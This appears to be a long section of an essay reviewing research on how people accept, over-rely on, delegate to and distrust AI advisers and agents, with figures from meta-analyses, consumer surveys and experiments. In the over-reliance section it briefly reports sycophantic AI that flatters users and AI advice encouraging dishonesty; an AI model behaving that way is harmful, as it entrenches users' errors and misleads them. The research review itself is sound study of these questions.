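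Li and colleagues then estimated how each feature of the studies affected acceptance of AI, holding the others constant. Acceptance was 0.475 higher when people perceived the AI as more capable than humans, the largest increase they found. It was 0.204 lower for moral tasks and 0.228 lower for tasks involving sensitive personal information. Participants who could earn extra for doing well were 0.360 more favourable to AI. Telling people how the AI worked made no clear difference, though that estimate is based on only seven effect sizes.

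These results conflict less than they seem to. Weighting Qin and colleagues' four averages by their number of effect sizes gives an overall average of about −0.23, almost the same as Zehnle and colleagues' figure. The "small aversion" in the other two papers may therefore largely result from averaging tasks where people like AI with a greater number where they don't. A different selection of tasks would change the average even if nobody's attitudes changed.

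The capability estimates also agree fairly well. Adding 0.475 to Li and colleagues' average of −0.15 gives a modest preference for AI of about 0.3, close to the 0.27 in Qin and colleagues' first row. But this match is rough, because when Li and colleagues looked at capability without adjusting for anything else, it raised acceptance by only 0.26, which would leave people barely in favour of the machine. The agreement is also weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be, because the papers probably share many of the same experiments.

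The findings on robots are harder to reconcile. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots and other AI with a body, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms. Both could be true if people welcome robots for impersonal jobs that robots do well and dislike them elsewhere, but the abstracts don't establish whether this is the case.

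Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by 0.020 a year. At that rate, an average of −0.15 would reach zero in seven or eight years, though Zehnle and colleagues' figures suggest that it is already close to zero. A trend across published studies is a poor basis for a forecast, because researchers also changed which systems and tasks they studied.

### How few studies involve a better machine

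Only 21 of Li and colleagues' 287 effect sizes concern AI that people perceived as more capable than humans. In the other 266 (about 93%), the AI was no more capable or the study did not specify. These provide little evidence about why people refuse a machine that outperforms them. For example, someone who prefers a doctor to an AI of unstated quality is not, as far as she knows, rejecting better care.

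Qin and colleagues put a much larger share of their evidence, about a third, in the "more capable" group, largely because of how they counted. Their coders rated how capable AI seems at each kind of task, whether or not the original participants saw it that way. A participant in one of those experiments may have thought the machine was worse than a person. If so, her choice was consistent with her mistaken belief.

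An independent test record could change the traveller's mind if she refuses a better booking agent because she doesn't know it is better, but not if she already knows and refuses anyway. The estimate of 0.475 suggests that ignorance explains a good part of the refusals, but it comes from comparing different studies, which may differ in other ways.

Only seven of Li and colleagues' 287 effect sizes come from a real-world setting, too few to show whether people behave differently there. Zehnle and colleagues found that effects shrink as experiments become more realistic, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the aversion.

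The evidence also comes from older kinds of software. Every study in Qin and colleagues' list dates from 2022 or earlier, and some are from around 2000. Participants judged automated job interviews, early robo-advisers and aids for spotting objects in photographs. Hardly any of them could have used a chatbot that writes fluent prose, let alone a program that books a flight.

### Objections to how researchers measure aversion

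In many experiments, participants learn more about the human than about the machine. They can assume that an "experienced physician" has years of training, but the phrase "a computer program" gives them little idea of how good the program is. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, argue that such descriptions favour the human, and that participants who prefer the physician may be making a sensible guess about which is more competent.

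To remove this advantage, they described both options in the same terms. In their first experiment, 211 people in Britain imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each came with an estimated profit of 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the investor or made it automatically. Participants saw the two options side by side in a summary table. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, a slight lean towards the expert that was not statistically significant (d = −0.11, p = .127).

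Schaap and colleagues take this as evidence against a default aversion to algorithms, and it is good evidence against a large one. But with 211 participants, the result is compatible with an effect anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.03, a range that includes the averages in the meta-analyses by Li and colleagues and by Zehnle and colleagues. Equal information may have removed the aversion, or the aversion may have been small from the start.

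The investment in this study was also imaginary, a weakness the study shares with most of the literature. Schaap and colleagues cite a study by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people's stated preference for human advice did not predict whether they used it. When money is at stake, investors seem fairly indifferent to whether a person or an algorithm manages it. Irlenbusch describes an experiment on delegated investing by Germann and Merkle, who found no general algorithm aversion. Investors cared more about returns than about their source, but they had trouble telling skill from luck, which slowed their move to the better-performing algorithm.

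However, real behaviour isn't always more favourable to machines. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments, describes a field experiment with sales calls for financial services. Chatbots sold about as much as experienced salespeople when customers did not know that a bot was calling. When the bot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers then said that the bots were less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although recordings of the calls showed no difference in performance. Irlenbusch cites a more recent case in which drivers' response rate fell by 11% when a truck-sharing platform disclosed that its caller was an AI.

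These consequences are much larger and more practical than a quarter of a point on a rating scale. But both bots worked for the company that placed the call. A customer who hangs up on an automated salesman may misjudge its knowledge of loans while correctly seeing that the call was not for her benefit. She would have had the same reason to hang up on the human, so the disclosure probably did expose some bias against machines, but it doesn't show how she would treat an agent working for her.

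Another objection, raised by Logg and colleagues, is that many experiments compare an algorithm with the participant's own judgement. People overrate their own judgement and discount nearly everyone's advice, so a participant who ignores an algorithm may be discounting advice in general rather than distrusting algorithms. Comparing the algorithm with a doctor raises a different problem, because nobody knows how much weight one expert's opinion deserves. Logg and colleagues therefore kept the advice the same and changed only whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an algorithm.

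The wording of a label can still affect the result. In the song experiment, some people read "An algorithm estimated", while others read that the forecast was an aggregation of 275 other participants. Someone who read the first phrase could imagine a sophisticated program with years of sales data. It would then be reasonable for her to give the forecast more weight, and her doing so would be little evidence of whether she likes machines. "Robot", "algorithm" and "AI assistant" evidently suggest different things too, as Zehnle and colleagues found when they compared labels.

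Labels can also change how much people value something they have already judged. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Friedrichsen and colleagues in which listeners valued AI-generated music as highly as human music until they learned where it came from. Their appreciation of it and the price they would pay then dropped sharply. In auctions of artworks, by contrast, Lane and colleagues found that people would pay nearly the same on average for human and AI art. The small average difference concealed both enthusiasm and distrust. People who liked technology paid more for the AI's work when they knew its origin, while people hostile to AI strongly preferred the human's.

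### When people rely on AI too much

Irlenbusch argues that researchers should ask whether people rely on AI when its performance justifies it, rather than whether they trust it too much or too little in general. He calls such reliance "calibrated". Under-reliance means rejecting useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well, and over-reliance means following it despite evidence that it doesn't.

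Weight on advice shows why neither high nor low reliance is good in itself. Suppose a person's own estimates are typically off by 20 pounds, and that her errors and her adviser's are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. The weight that minimises her squared error is then

(her error)² / [(her error)² + (the adviser's error)²].

If the adviser is typically off by 10 pounds, the best weight is 400/500, or 80%. If the adviser is typically off by 40 pounds, it is only 20%. The next table shows how she fares at the two average weights from the photograph experiment:

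| Adviser's typical error | Best weight on advice | Her typical error at a weight of 30% | Her typical error at a weight of 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pounds | 80% | 14.3 pounds | 11.9 pounds |
| 20 pounds | 50% | 15.2 pounds | 14.2 pounds |
| 40 pounds | 20% | 18.4 pounds | 21.1 pounds |

Extra trust in an algorithm makes people more accurate when its advice is good. Algorithm appreciation helped Logg and colleagues' participants because the advice they received was excellent. A person who places the same extra trust in the bad adviser in the last row does worse than if she had ignored the advice.

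In a 2024 paper that Irlenbusch summarises, Chevrier and colleagues found that participants were more likely to follow deficient advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result. The researchers call this algorithm credulity. In the same year, Klingbeil and colleagues found that people may follow AI advice even when it contradicts the information in front of them.

People also seem insensitive to how reliable a system is. Diecidue and colleagues reported in 2026 that decision-makers can fail to respond adequately when a machine's predictions become more or less likely to be accurate. This insensitivity will tend to make the same person rely too little on a very good system and too much on a mediocre one.

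Over-reliance can do harm even when no forecast is involved. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them, made people more convinced that they were right and less inclined to repair a conflict with another person. These users may feel that they have had good advice, and they have little reason to seek a second opinion. Labelling AI advice does not reliably protect people either. Irlenbusch, Leib and colleagues found in 2024 that people followed AI advice encouraging dishonesty to a similar extent whether or not they knew it came from an AI.

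Delegating to a machine can encourage dishonesty. In experiments that Köbis and colleagues published in 2025, people were more likely to get a machine to cheat for them when they could set it a general goal or train it with examples than when they had to give it explicit instructions. A vague instruction let them benefit from the dishonesty without explicitly asking for it. A traveller who tells her agent to get a refund "however you can" is giving the same kind of instruction.

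Some harms of relying on AI appear only later. Hausman and colleagues found in 2025 that students' grades rose in university courses where AI could help with the work, but they were concerned that over-reliance may leave gaps in what students know. Fischer and colleagues found the same year that unrestricted access to an AI tutor improved test performance without reducing how much students read for themselves. The two results are compatible because using a tutor to learn is different from using a program to finish an assignment. A person who stops practising a skill also gradually loses the ability to notice the machine's mistakes.

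Organisations also make both errors. In a field experiment on screening teachers in Ghana, Awuah and colleagues found that full automation did better than human evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading. In a study of loans, Wang and colleagues found that people made better decisions than the AI when they managed to correct its bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information about the case.

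Irlenbusch takes experiments like these as evidence that such errors occur and of what causes them, but not of how common each one is. Work by Fügener and colleagues from 2022 suggests why people find it hard to avoid both. Teams of humans and AI outperformed the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to pass to the humans. When the humans chose which cases to give to the AI, they struggled because they could not tell which ones were difficult for them. The traveller faces the same problem when she decides which bookings to make herself. She may keep the complicated fares on which she makes expensive mistakes and hand over the simple ones she would have got right.

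## Why people will take advice but keep the final decision

Most people who would let a program look for something to buy would not let it pay. PYMNTS found that more than half of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 6% would let one make a purchase on its own. The research firm Gartner surveyed 322 American consumers in January 2026. IT-Online reports that 31% would let AI narrow their choices of household supplies, but no more than 11% would let it decide what to buy, even in lower-stakes categories such as household supplies and personal care.

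The marketing company Zeta surveyed 2,000 American adults who use AI for shopping. According to The Paypers, 92% were confident in AI's recommendations, but only 9% would let it buy holiday gifts within a budget without reviewing each one. Another 50% would allow it if they approved each purchase first, and 40% would rather complete the purchases themselves.

A survey by Croud, a media and creative agency, seems to contradict this. ConsumerAffairs reports that 69% of the more than 2,000 American consumers surveyed said they would let AI buy something for them without approving each purchase.

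### Why the surveys disagree

Croud's 69% includes anyone who would let AI buy at least one thing. Someone who would let it buy only groceries is counted, but might well say no if PYMNTS asked whether an agent may make purchases on its own. Half of Croud's respondents were comfortable with AI buying products in at least three categories. If the survey had offered a dozen categories, these answers would be consistent with average approval as low as 14% per category, close to Gartner's figure.

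The questions also differ in what the shopper gives up. Gartner asked about letting AI decide what to buy, while Croud asked about letting AI make purchases without the shopper approving each one. Shoppers can allow such purchases and still decide what to buy. Amazon's assistant, for example, can buy an item the customer has chosen when its price falls to a level she has set, and she then has 24 hours to cancel.

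The product matters too. Croud's respondents were most comfortable delegating groceries and household essentials, which they buy repeatedly and can easily replace. Zeta asked about gifts, where taste counts and a bad choice can be embarrassing. Croud commissioned and announced its survey itself and gave no detailed field dates, so its 69% deserves some caution even as an answer to the question Croud asked.

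These figures don't include a comparison with human assistants. If only 9% of people would let even a human assistant buy their gifts without review, Zeta's result would be little evidence of distrust specific to software. The reluctance may also come from other concerns, since some shoppers suspect that sellers pay for recommendations, and the 77% of Zeta's respondents who would not give an agent their card details and address may fear fraud. To find out whether people want the final say for its own sake, researchers have to rule out these other reasons.

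### What people pay to decide for themselves

People who insist on deciding may just think that they will decide better. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) separated this belief from the wish for control. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and they separately estimated how likely each bet was to pay off. If they had cared only about money, their own estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to decide for themselves, a sacrifice the paper calls the control premium.

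Overconfidence can't explain that premium, because the calculation takes people's beliefs as given, but it does add to the money they lose by keeping control. In the 2012 working-paper version of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20% more likely to keep control than people with accurate beliefs and an interest only in money would have been. The control premium was the only possible explanation for 34% of this excess, and overconfidence explained some of the rest. A good track record might remove the part of the traveller's refusal that comes from overconfidence, but it would not change her taste for control.

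A bet on a quiz answer also involves some pride in one's own knowledge, and nobody in that experiment handed over a decision. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) tested something closer to delegation in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. A principal could keep the right to run a project or pass it to an agent. Whoever held the right chose between two versions of the project, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent, and paid for effort that raised the project's chance of success. The principal stated the lowest effort by the agent at which she would give up the right. At exactly that effort, she should find keeping the right and giving it up equally attractive.

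Each option is a gamble with known odds and payoffs. Later in the experiment, the researchers showed the principals both gambles again, without mentioning delegation, and measured how much money each was worth to them. If the right to decide had no value of its own, the two gambles would have been worth the same. On average, the principals valued the gamble under the agent's control 16.7% more. A principal with an average preference for control would give up a gamble worth $90 to her only for one worth at least $105 under the agent's control.

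Most participants put a positive value on the right to decide, and this held in all ten versions of the game. The value rose with the amount at stake, so it should still matter in larger decisions. It was also higher when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people kept control because they feared disloyalty. Some refusals to delegate therefore have little to do with distrust.

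Accepting a worse result to keep control is not necessarily a mistake. It depends on how much better the agent would do. In the earlier invented example, doing a task herself was worth 70 to a user and delegating it to a loyal agent was worth 93. If she wants 16.7% more before she gives up control, she will delegate once the agent offers about 82, so she should still hand over this task. She could reasonably turn down an agent worth 78. How much people value control presumably also varies by task, since more people enjoy choosing a holiday than choosing bin bags.

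### How a small adjustment changes people's choices

People will give up most of their control if they can keep a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. If they chose the model, some participants had to use its 20 forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

| Study and task | Participants | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose it when they could change it |
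|---|---|---|---|
| 1, students' test scores | 288 | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any 10 forecasts by any amount) |
| 2, states' airline passengers | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77% (any 10 forecasts by any amount) |
| 3, students' test scores | 816 | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |

The most surprising figure is the 68% who accepted the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles. The researchers told participants in Study 1 that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so someone who accepts it only if they can make such a small change gains almost no protection against its mistakes. People didn't even use all the freedom they had. Those who could move each forecast by two percentiles moved it by 1.3 on average, and those who could move it by ten moved it by 5.

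In Studies 1 and 3, people who could make limited changes forecast more accurately and earned more. They did better because more of them used the model; their own forecasting ability was no better than other participants'. In Study 2, people who could change ten forecasts as much as they liked chose the model far more often than those who could change nothing, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Those who used the model moved those ten forecasts by 4.2 ranks on average, about the size of the model's typical error. People who could move each forecast by at most five ranks did slightly better than those who could change nothing, though that difference could be due to chance (p = .097).

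It therefore seems better to limit the size of people's changes than to limit how many they make. In a fourth experiment, with 818 people, those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied after using it, forgave its errors more readily, and were more willing to keep using it. Over time, people whose adjustments were limited also performed better than people who could adjust freely.

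Dietvorst and colleagues present letting people make small adjustments as a way to get them to use good algorithms, and it works. But it could also get people to use bad ones, because they feel comfortable with much less control than they would need to protect themselves. A booking site could let a traveller choose her seat and meal while its agent picked an overpriced flight, and she might accept the arrangement because she felt in charge.

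### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Forecasters who adjust a model's forecasts still don't let it act for them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested delegation directly by giving 243 people three kinds of help from the same language model. Participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and the chips were worth different amounts to different players. In one game, an adviser suggested each move, and the player could edit or ignore the suggestion. In another, a coach commented on the player's own plan. In the third, a delegate made the move, and the player could read its reasons but not veto the move. Players could always decline the help and act alone.

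When the researchers asked participants which kind of help they would want in future, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. Yet only access to the delegate seemed to make groups better off. Groups without AI achieved about 54% of the largest possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate raised that share by about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the coach and less than 1 for the adviser.

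The evidence for the delegate's advantage is weak. The effect was significant on its own (p = .033) but not after the researchers corrected for three comparisons (p = .10). The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the model took more than ten seconds of that time to respond. People with an adviser or coach therefore had less time to think about what it said, while the delegate could act immediately.

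Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter", meaning that people edited or ignored good suggestions, but their figures only partly support this. Accepted offers that players made with the adviser's help created an average joint gain of 3.20, close to the delegate's 3.29. The difference was larger for offers that people made without help, which created 3.11 in games with a delegate and 2.68 in games with an adviser. The delegates seem to have improved trading for everyone, perhaps by making better offers to the other players.

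If so, the players who preferred the adviser weren't obviously foolish. Much of the benefit of delegating went to other people, and the player's own gain was small enough that it could have been chance (p = .067). The researchers had also deliberately not told players that the model traded better than people do. Players' behaviour was also much less lopsided than their stated preferences. When they had the adviser, 72% used it for at least one proposal, and 65% used the delegate.

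### When the right to override costs more than it saves

A pricing experiment gives a clearer example of people destroying an agent's advantage by overruling it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people play the role of firms. The firms competed in pairs to sell the same product, and every customer bought from the cheaper one. If both charged the highest price customers would pay, each earned 120 a round. A firm could earn 180 by undercutting its rival once, but the rival could then retaliate by cutting its own price.

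A hundred participants set prices without help. The rest could adopt an algorithm at the start of each game. The algorithm had learned in simulations to keep prices high, to punish undercutting, and to return to the high price once both firms had charged the punishment price together. In one version, adopters gave up all pricing decisions until the game ended. In the other, the algorithm recommended prices that they could override in any round. About 53% adopted the algorithm when they had to hand over control, and 82% when they could override it. Adoption fell in both versions as people gained experience.

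The right to override made the algorithm more popular but much less profitable:

| Average profit per round | Both firms adopted it | One firm adopted it: adopter's profit | One firm adopted it: rival's profit | Neither adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 120 | 57 | 95 | 50 |
| Override allowed | 69 | 61 | 61 | 70 |

When both participants adopted the algorithm and could override it, they earned 43% less than pairs that had handed over control, and about the same as the few pairs in the same version who did not adopt it. Depending on the game, participants followed a recommendation to charge the high price only 50% to 79% of the time. When they undercut instead, they set off a punishment, and then often ignored the recommendation that would have ended it.

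Participants had practised against the algorithm and seen how it performed in an earlier experiment, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why they overrode it. Refusing to delegate fully was easier to justify, since a firm that delegated alone earned 57 while its rival earned 95. In about a third of the markets where only one firm delegated, the rival repeatedly undercut the algorithm and then matched its punishment price just long enough to restore the high price. Firms that delegated earned only 21 a round against this tactic, and someone who had experienced it might well refuse to delegate again. On average, though, delegating still paid better whatever the rival did.

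The algorithm made its money by keeping prices high, so customers did not lose when its profits fell. But the experiment shows that a veto is especially costly when an algorithm's advantage comes from following a plan consistently. A few overrides were enough to ruin that advantage. An investment program that buys steadily through good and bad years has the same weakness. If its owner overrules it just once, by selling everything after a crash, she may lose most of what it would have earned her.

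### Betrayal by a person and by a machine

People might also keep the final say because losing money through an agent's disloyalty would hurt more than losing it through bad luck. Economists call this betrayal aversion, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser measured it in *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004) by comparing two games with identical payoffs. As Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe it, a participant in one game could keep $10 or pass it to a stranger, who would then have $30 to divide. The stranger could split the money evenly, $15 each, or keep $22 and return $8. In the other game, chance decided between these two outcomes. Participants in each game stated the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would give up the certain $10.

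Someone who cared only about average earnings would take the risk if the good outcome had a probability of at least 29%. According to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, people generally asked for 30% to 40% when chance decided the outcome. When a person decided it, people in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil asked for 10 to 20 percentage points more. *Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, found that people in six countries, including China, Oman and Turkey, generally asked for better odds from a person than from chance.

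Betrayal aversion can make people turn down good opportunities. Suppose 45% of strangers would split the money evenly. Trusting a stranger instead of keeping the $10 is then worth $11.15 on average. A participant who would accept a 35% chance when a coin or lottery decides the outcome, but insists on 50% when a person does, will keep the $10 and give up an average of $1.15. She may feel that avoiding the risk of being cheated is worth the lost money.

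Software falls somewhere between a person, who can betray someone's trust, and a lottery, which can't because it has no choice about the outcome. Vanneste and Puranam, in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, argue that people's trust in AI depends on how agentic it seems, meaning how far it appears to think, plan and act for itself. An AI that seems more agentic will also seem more capable, which increases trust. But people will expect to feel worse if it lets them down, which reduces trust. Giving an agent a name and a voice could therefore increase or reduce trust.

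An invented example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose the traveller gains $20 when an agent serves her well and loses $40 when it doesn't. She thinks a plain program has an 80% chance of serving her well, so using it is worth $8 on average. A friendly voice makes the same program seem a little more capable, so she raises the chance to 85%. If a failure cost her only money, using it would now be worth $11. But if a failure would also feel like a betrayal, and she would pay $30 to avoid that feeling, using it is worth only $6.50. She is then less inclined to use the friendly program than the plain one, even though she trusts its skill more.

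Vanneste and Puranam add that when an AI seems very agentic, people judge the AI itself and pay less attention to its designer. As INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* puts it, "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." This could mislead users, because who pays the company behind an agent largely determines whose interests it serves.

The first experiments suggest that people fear betrayal by machines less than betrayal by other people. In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, Kormylo and colleagues set up an experimental financial market in which a human adviser and an algorithm posed the same risk of betrayal. Betrayal aversion made people significantly less willing to delegate to the human, and refusing his advice reduced their later earnings by 20%. The researchers found no betrayal aversion towards the algorithm and no loss of earnings.

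In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025) used a trust game in which the second player was either a person or a machine that made each choice with the same probability as people did. Participants trusted the machine more, even after the researchers accounted for their beliefs about how others would behave and their attitudes to unknown odds. Software that reads facial expressions also detected more anger towards the human players than towards the machine while participants were deciding.

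These results fit Vanneste and Puranam's claim that betrayal hurts more when it comes from something that seems to make choices. But the results come from comparing people with machines, so they don't show that people will fear betrayal more from a talkative agent with a name than from a plain one.

People may even prefer machines when they have to delegate a decision. *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) found in three studies that people were more willing to delegate decisions to AI than to other humans, especially when the decision could lead to a loss. Making the process transparent increased delegation to humans but not to AI. These results are hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis by Li, Lai and Wang, in which acceptance of AI, compared with humans, was 0.335 lower when the AI acted than when it only advised. The difference may partly depend on who the human alternative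 is. In a trust game, it is a stranger who can keep the money, whereas someone considering a medical AI usually compares it with a doctor.

Fear of betrayal is therefore an unlikely explanation for why only 6% to 11% of shoppers would let AI make purchases for them. Shoppers could even be too relaxed about being betrayed by AI. In Delle Foglie and colleagues' game, the machine was as likely as a person to take the larger share, so those who trusted it more were no safer. A shopper loses the same $60 whether a travel agent misleads her for a commission or a program does so on a company's instructions, and in both cases a person chose to mislead her.

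### When a veto is worth keeping

A veto works like insurance, which the user pays for with her time and with the good decisions she wrongly overturns. Suppose the traveller's agent chooses well on 95% of bookings, and a bad choice costs her $200. By reviewing each booking, she catches 60% of the bad choices, which saves her an average of $6. She also overrules 10% of the good choices and loses $30 each time, and the review takes $1 worth of time. The veto is worth about $2 per booking. The same habit can become a waste of money as the agent improves:

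| Good choices by the agent | Cost of a bad choice | Good choices she overrules | Value of the veto per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $200 | 10% | $2.15 |
| 99% | $200 | 10% | −$2.77 |
| 99% | $1,000 | 10% | $2.03 |
| 99% | $200 | None | $0.20 |

With the better agent, the veto costs more than it saves unless a bad choice would be very expensive or she stops overruling good ones. She can avoid overruling good choices by checking only what she can judge better than the agent, such as which weekend her cousin is getting married and how her name appears in her passport. She probably doesn't know whether the fare will fall next Tuesday, and if she overrules the agent about that on a hunch, she is behaving like the participants who changed the model's forecasts by as much as they liked.

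A veto also covers only the mistakes she can see, so it does little to protect her from steering. People who have approved forty orders of cat food will probably not read the next one. If she reviews bookings that carelessly, she will catch fewer than the 60% of bad choices in the example.

Reviewing everything can also take more than a minute. Another Gartner survey, reported by IT-Online, covered 846 American consumers in late 2025. Of those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase, 54% said they had to double-check all the information it gave them. Some 62% said information from AI tools had wasted their time. People with that experience have good reason to keep the final decision, but it might be just as reasonable for them to stop asking AI for advice.

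When the seller will take a purchase back, the user can keep a veto without reviewing anything in advance. Amazon's 24-hour cancellation window works this way, and Zhu and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the agent acts unless the user objects within a set time. The agent can book a cheap fare before it disappears, and the traveller can still cancel that evening if she notices the date is wrong. This doesn't work for nonrefundable tickets, so she could let the agent book any refundable fare below $300 by itself and require it to ask about everything else.

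## Whether there is an uncanny valley for machine intelligence

A traveller could be satisfied with an agent's record, keep a veto over what it buys, and still find the agent unsettling. People often call this unease the "uncanny valley", a term first used for robots that look almost human. If a similar valley existed for intelligence, people would become less comfortable as agents became more capable, then more comfortable again once agents were capable enough. Distrust of very good agents might then fade as the agents improve.

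### Mori's curve and the evidence for it

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley in 1970. He suggested that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it looks almost but not quite human. Their liking then drops sharply as they find the robot eerie, and recovers only when the robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person.

Mori was writing about bodies. According to *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, he first presented the idea in connection with a prosthetic arm and suggested that movement would amplify the reaction. He also used corpses and zombies as examples. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025) consider these examples a problem in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, because a corpse may repel people by reminding them of death rather than by being almost human. Burleigh et al. point out in *Does the uncanny valley exist* that Mori's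 theory doesn't explain why almost-human things should seem eerie.

The evidence for the curve is mixed, but fairly good for robots' appearance. In experiments by Mathur and Reichling that Alipour and colleagues describe, people rated how human and how likable real robots' faces looked in pictures, and the ratings followed Mori's curve. *Understanding the Uncanny* also reports a robust valley for social robots. People rated highly humanlike robots as eerier and more often ended encounters with them early because they felt unnerved. The figures they disliked most included robots with a very humanlike head on a mechanical body, and real people wearing black contact lenses that hid their irises.

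Not everyone reacts this way. Tu and colleagues, whose work Alipour and colleagues also review, asked 255 people to rate robots' faces. Younger and middle-aged adults liked and trusted the almost-human faces less, but people over 60 preferred more humanlike ones.

### What counts as a valley

An uncanny valley is a fall in comfort followed by a recovery, so an experiment with only two conditions can't show one. Suppose people rate their comfort with four robots, from the least to the most humanlike, at 4, 6, 3 and 7. A researcher who tests only the middle two will conclude that humanlikeness puts people off, while one who tests only the first and last will conclude that people welcome it.

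Alipour and colleagues describe two standards for a proper test of the uncanny valley, one requiring at least three levels of humanlikeness and a stricter one requiring at least five. Researchers should also have people rate how humanlike each figure is, measure eeriness directly, and show that the dip departs significantly from a straight line. Many experiments fall short of these standards. Of the 53 studies they reviewed, four used a single figure and 19 used a narrow range, often only two.

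To show that a valley exists for intelligence, researchers would need the same evidence, but across several levels of intelligence instead of humanlikeness. "Machine intelligence" can refer to three things, however. An agent's manner is how it looks, sounds and talks. Its attributed mind is what people believe goes on inside it, which psychologists divide into experience (the capacity to feel pain, hunger or fear) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). Its competence is how well it does the job.

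How well a program performs, whether people think it has feelings, and how human it sounds can vary separately. A navigation app may find the best route every time without anyone thinking it has feelings, while a hotel chatbot may apologise warmly and keep quoting the wrong price.

Still, a machine's manner affects how much mind people attribute to it. *Noosemia* (2025) argues that people sense a mind in language models because the models converse fluently and users can't see how they do it. Advertising can have a similar effect without any change to the models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video presenting the models as companions rated the models' mental capacities at 2.76 on average, compared with 2.44 among people who watched no video.

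### Machines that seem to feel

In *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012), Gray and Wegner proposed that humanlike robots are unnerving because they seem able to feel. People regard feeling as essential to humans and absent from machines, so a machine that appears to feel violates a basic expectation.

*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) summarises two of Gray and Wegner's experiments. In one, people saw a robot with either its humanlike face or only its mechanical parts visible. They found the version with the face more unnerving, and the difference was linked to how much they thought the robot could feel, not how much they thought it could plan. In the other, people read about a computer whose appearance never changed. They found it more unnerving when told that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions than when told only that it could plan and act.

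These results are evidence against the idea that people simply fear clever machines. A booking agent needs to plan but doesn't need to feel or seem to feel anything, and planning was the less unsettling of the two capacities.

Gray and Wegner expected the opposite for people. They predicted that someone who can plan but not feel, such as a psychopath, would be unnerving because we expect other people to have feelings.

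Stein and Ohler (2017) changed what people believed about the speaker and kept the conversation the same. According to Inverse's *Researchers Discover an Uncanny Valley of the Mind*, participants used a chat program in virtual reality. The researchers told some of them that a person controlled the character they met and others that an AI did. Within each group, they told some that the character was following a script and others that it was choosing its own words. An AI that supposedly chose its own words seemed eerier than a scripted one, and human-controlled characters seemed far less eerie. But a person reading from a script seemed creepier than one speaking freely. Participants found the characters equally humanlike and attractive whoever they thought was in control, so appearance can't explain the difference.

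Both experiments show that attributing a mind to a machine can make it more unsettling, but neither included enough levels to show whether the unease later declines. Jang and colleagues review later studies that reproduced the effect, including with chatbots and smart speakers. In one set of experiments, people read about robots that were mere tools, robots that could plan, and robots that could feel. Eeriness increased at each step, which suggests a continued rise rather than a valley. Yam et al. (2021) tested the reverse and found that robots became less uncanny when people saw them as less capable of feeling.

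Other findings make the effect look weaker. Jang and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies, which found that a machine's physical appearance often mattered more than its supposed feelings. When people could see the machine as well as read about it, the description of its feelings made almost no difference. These findings may matter less for software that has no body.

A more sophisticated mind doesn't always make an agent eerier. Alipour and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Stein and colleagues in which 134 people judged agents that had either a humanlike figure or a text interface, and ran on either a simple algorithm or a complex AI. The humanlike figure was markedly eerier when it ran on the simple algorithm, but people were no less willing to use it again.

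People can also like a machine that they believe has a mind. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which a robot brought 48 participants food, offered to tidy the room and asked for their help. Those who saw the robot as acting of its own accord helped it 50% more quickly. However, this measure relied on participants' own ratings, so people who were already inclined to help may also have been inclined to see a mind.

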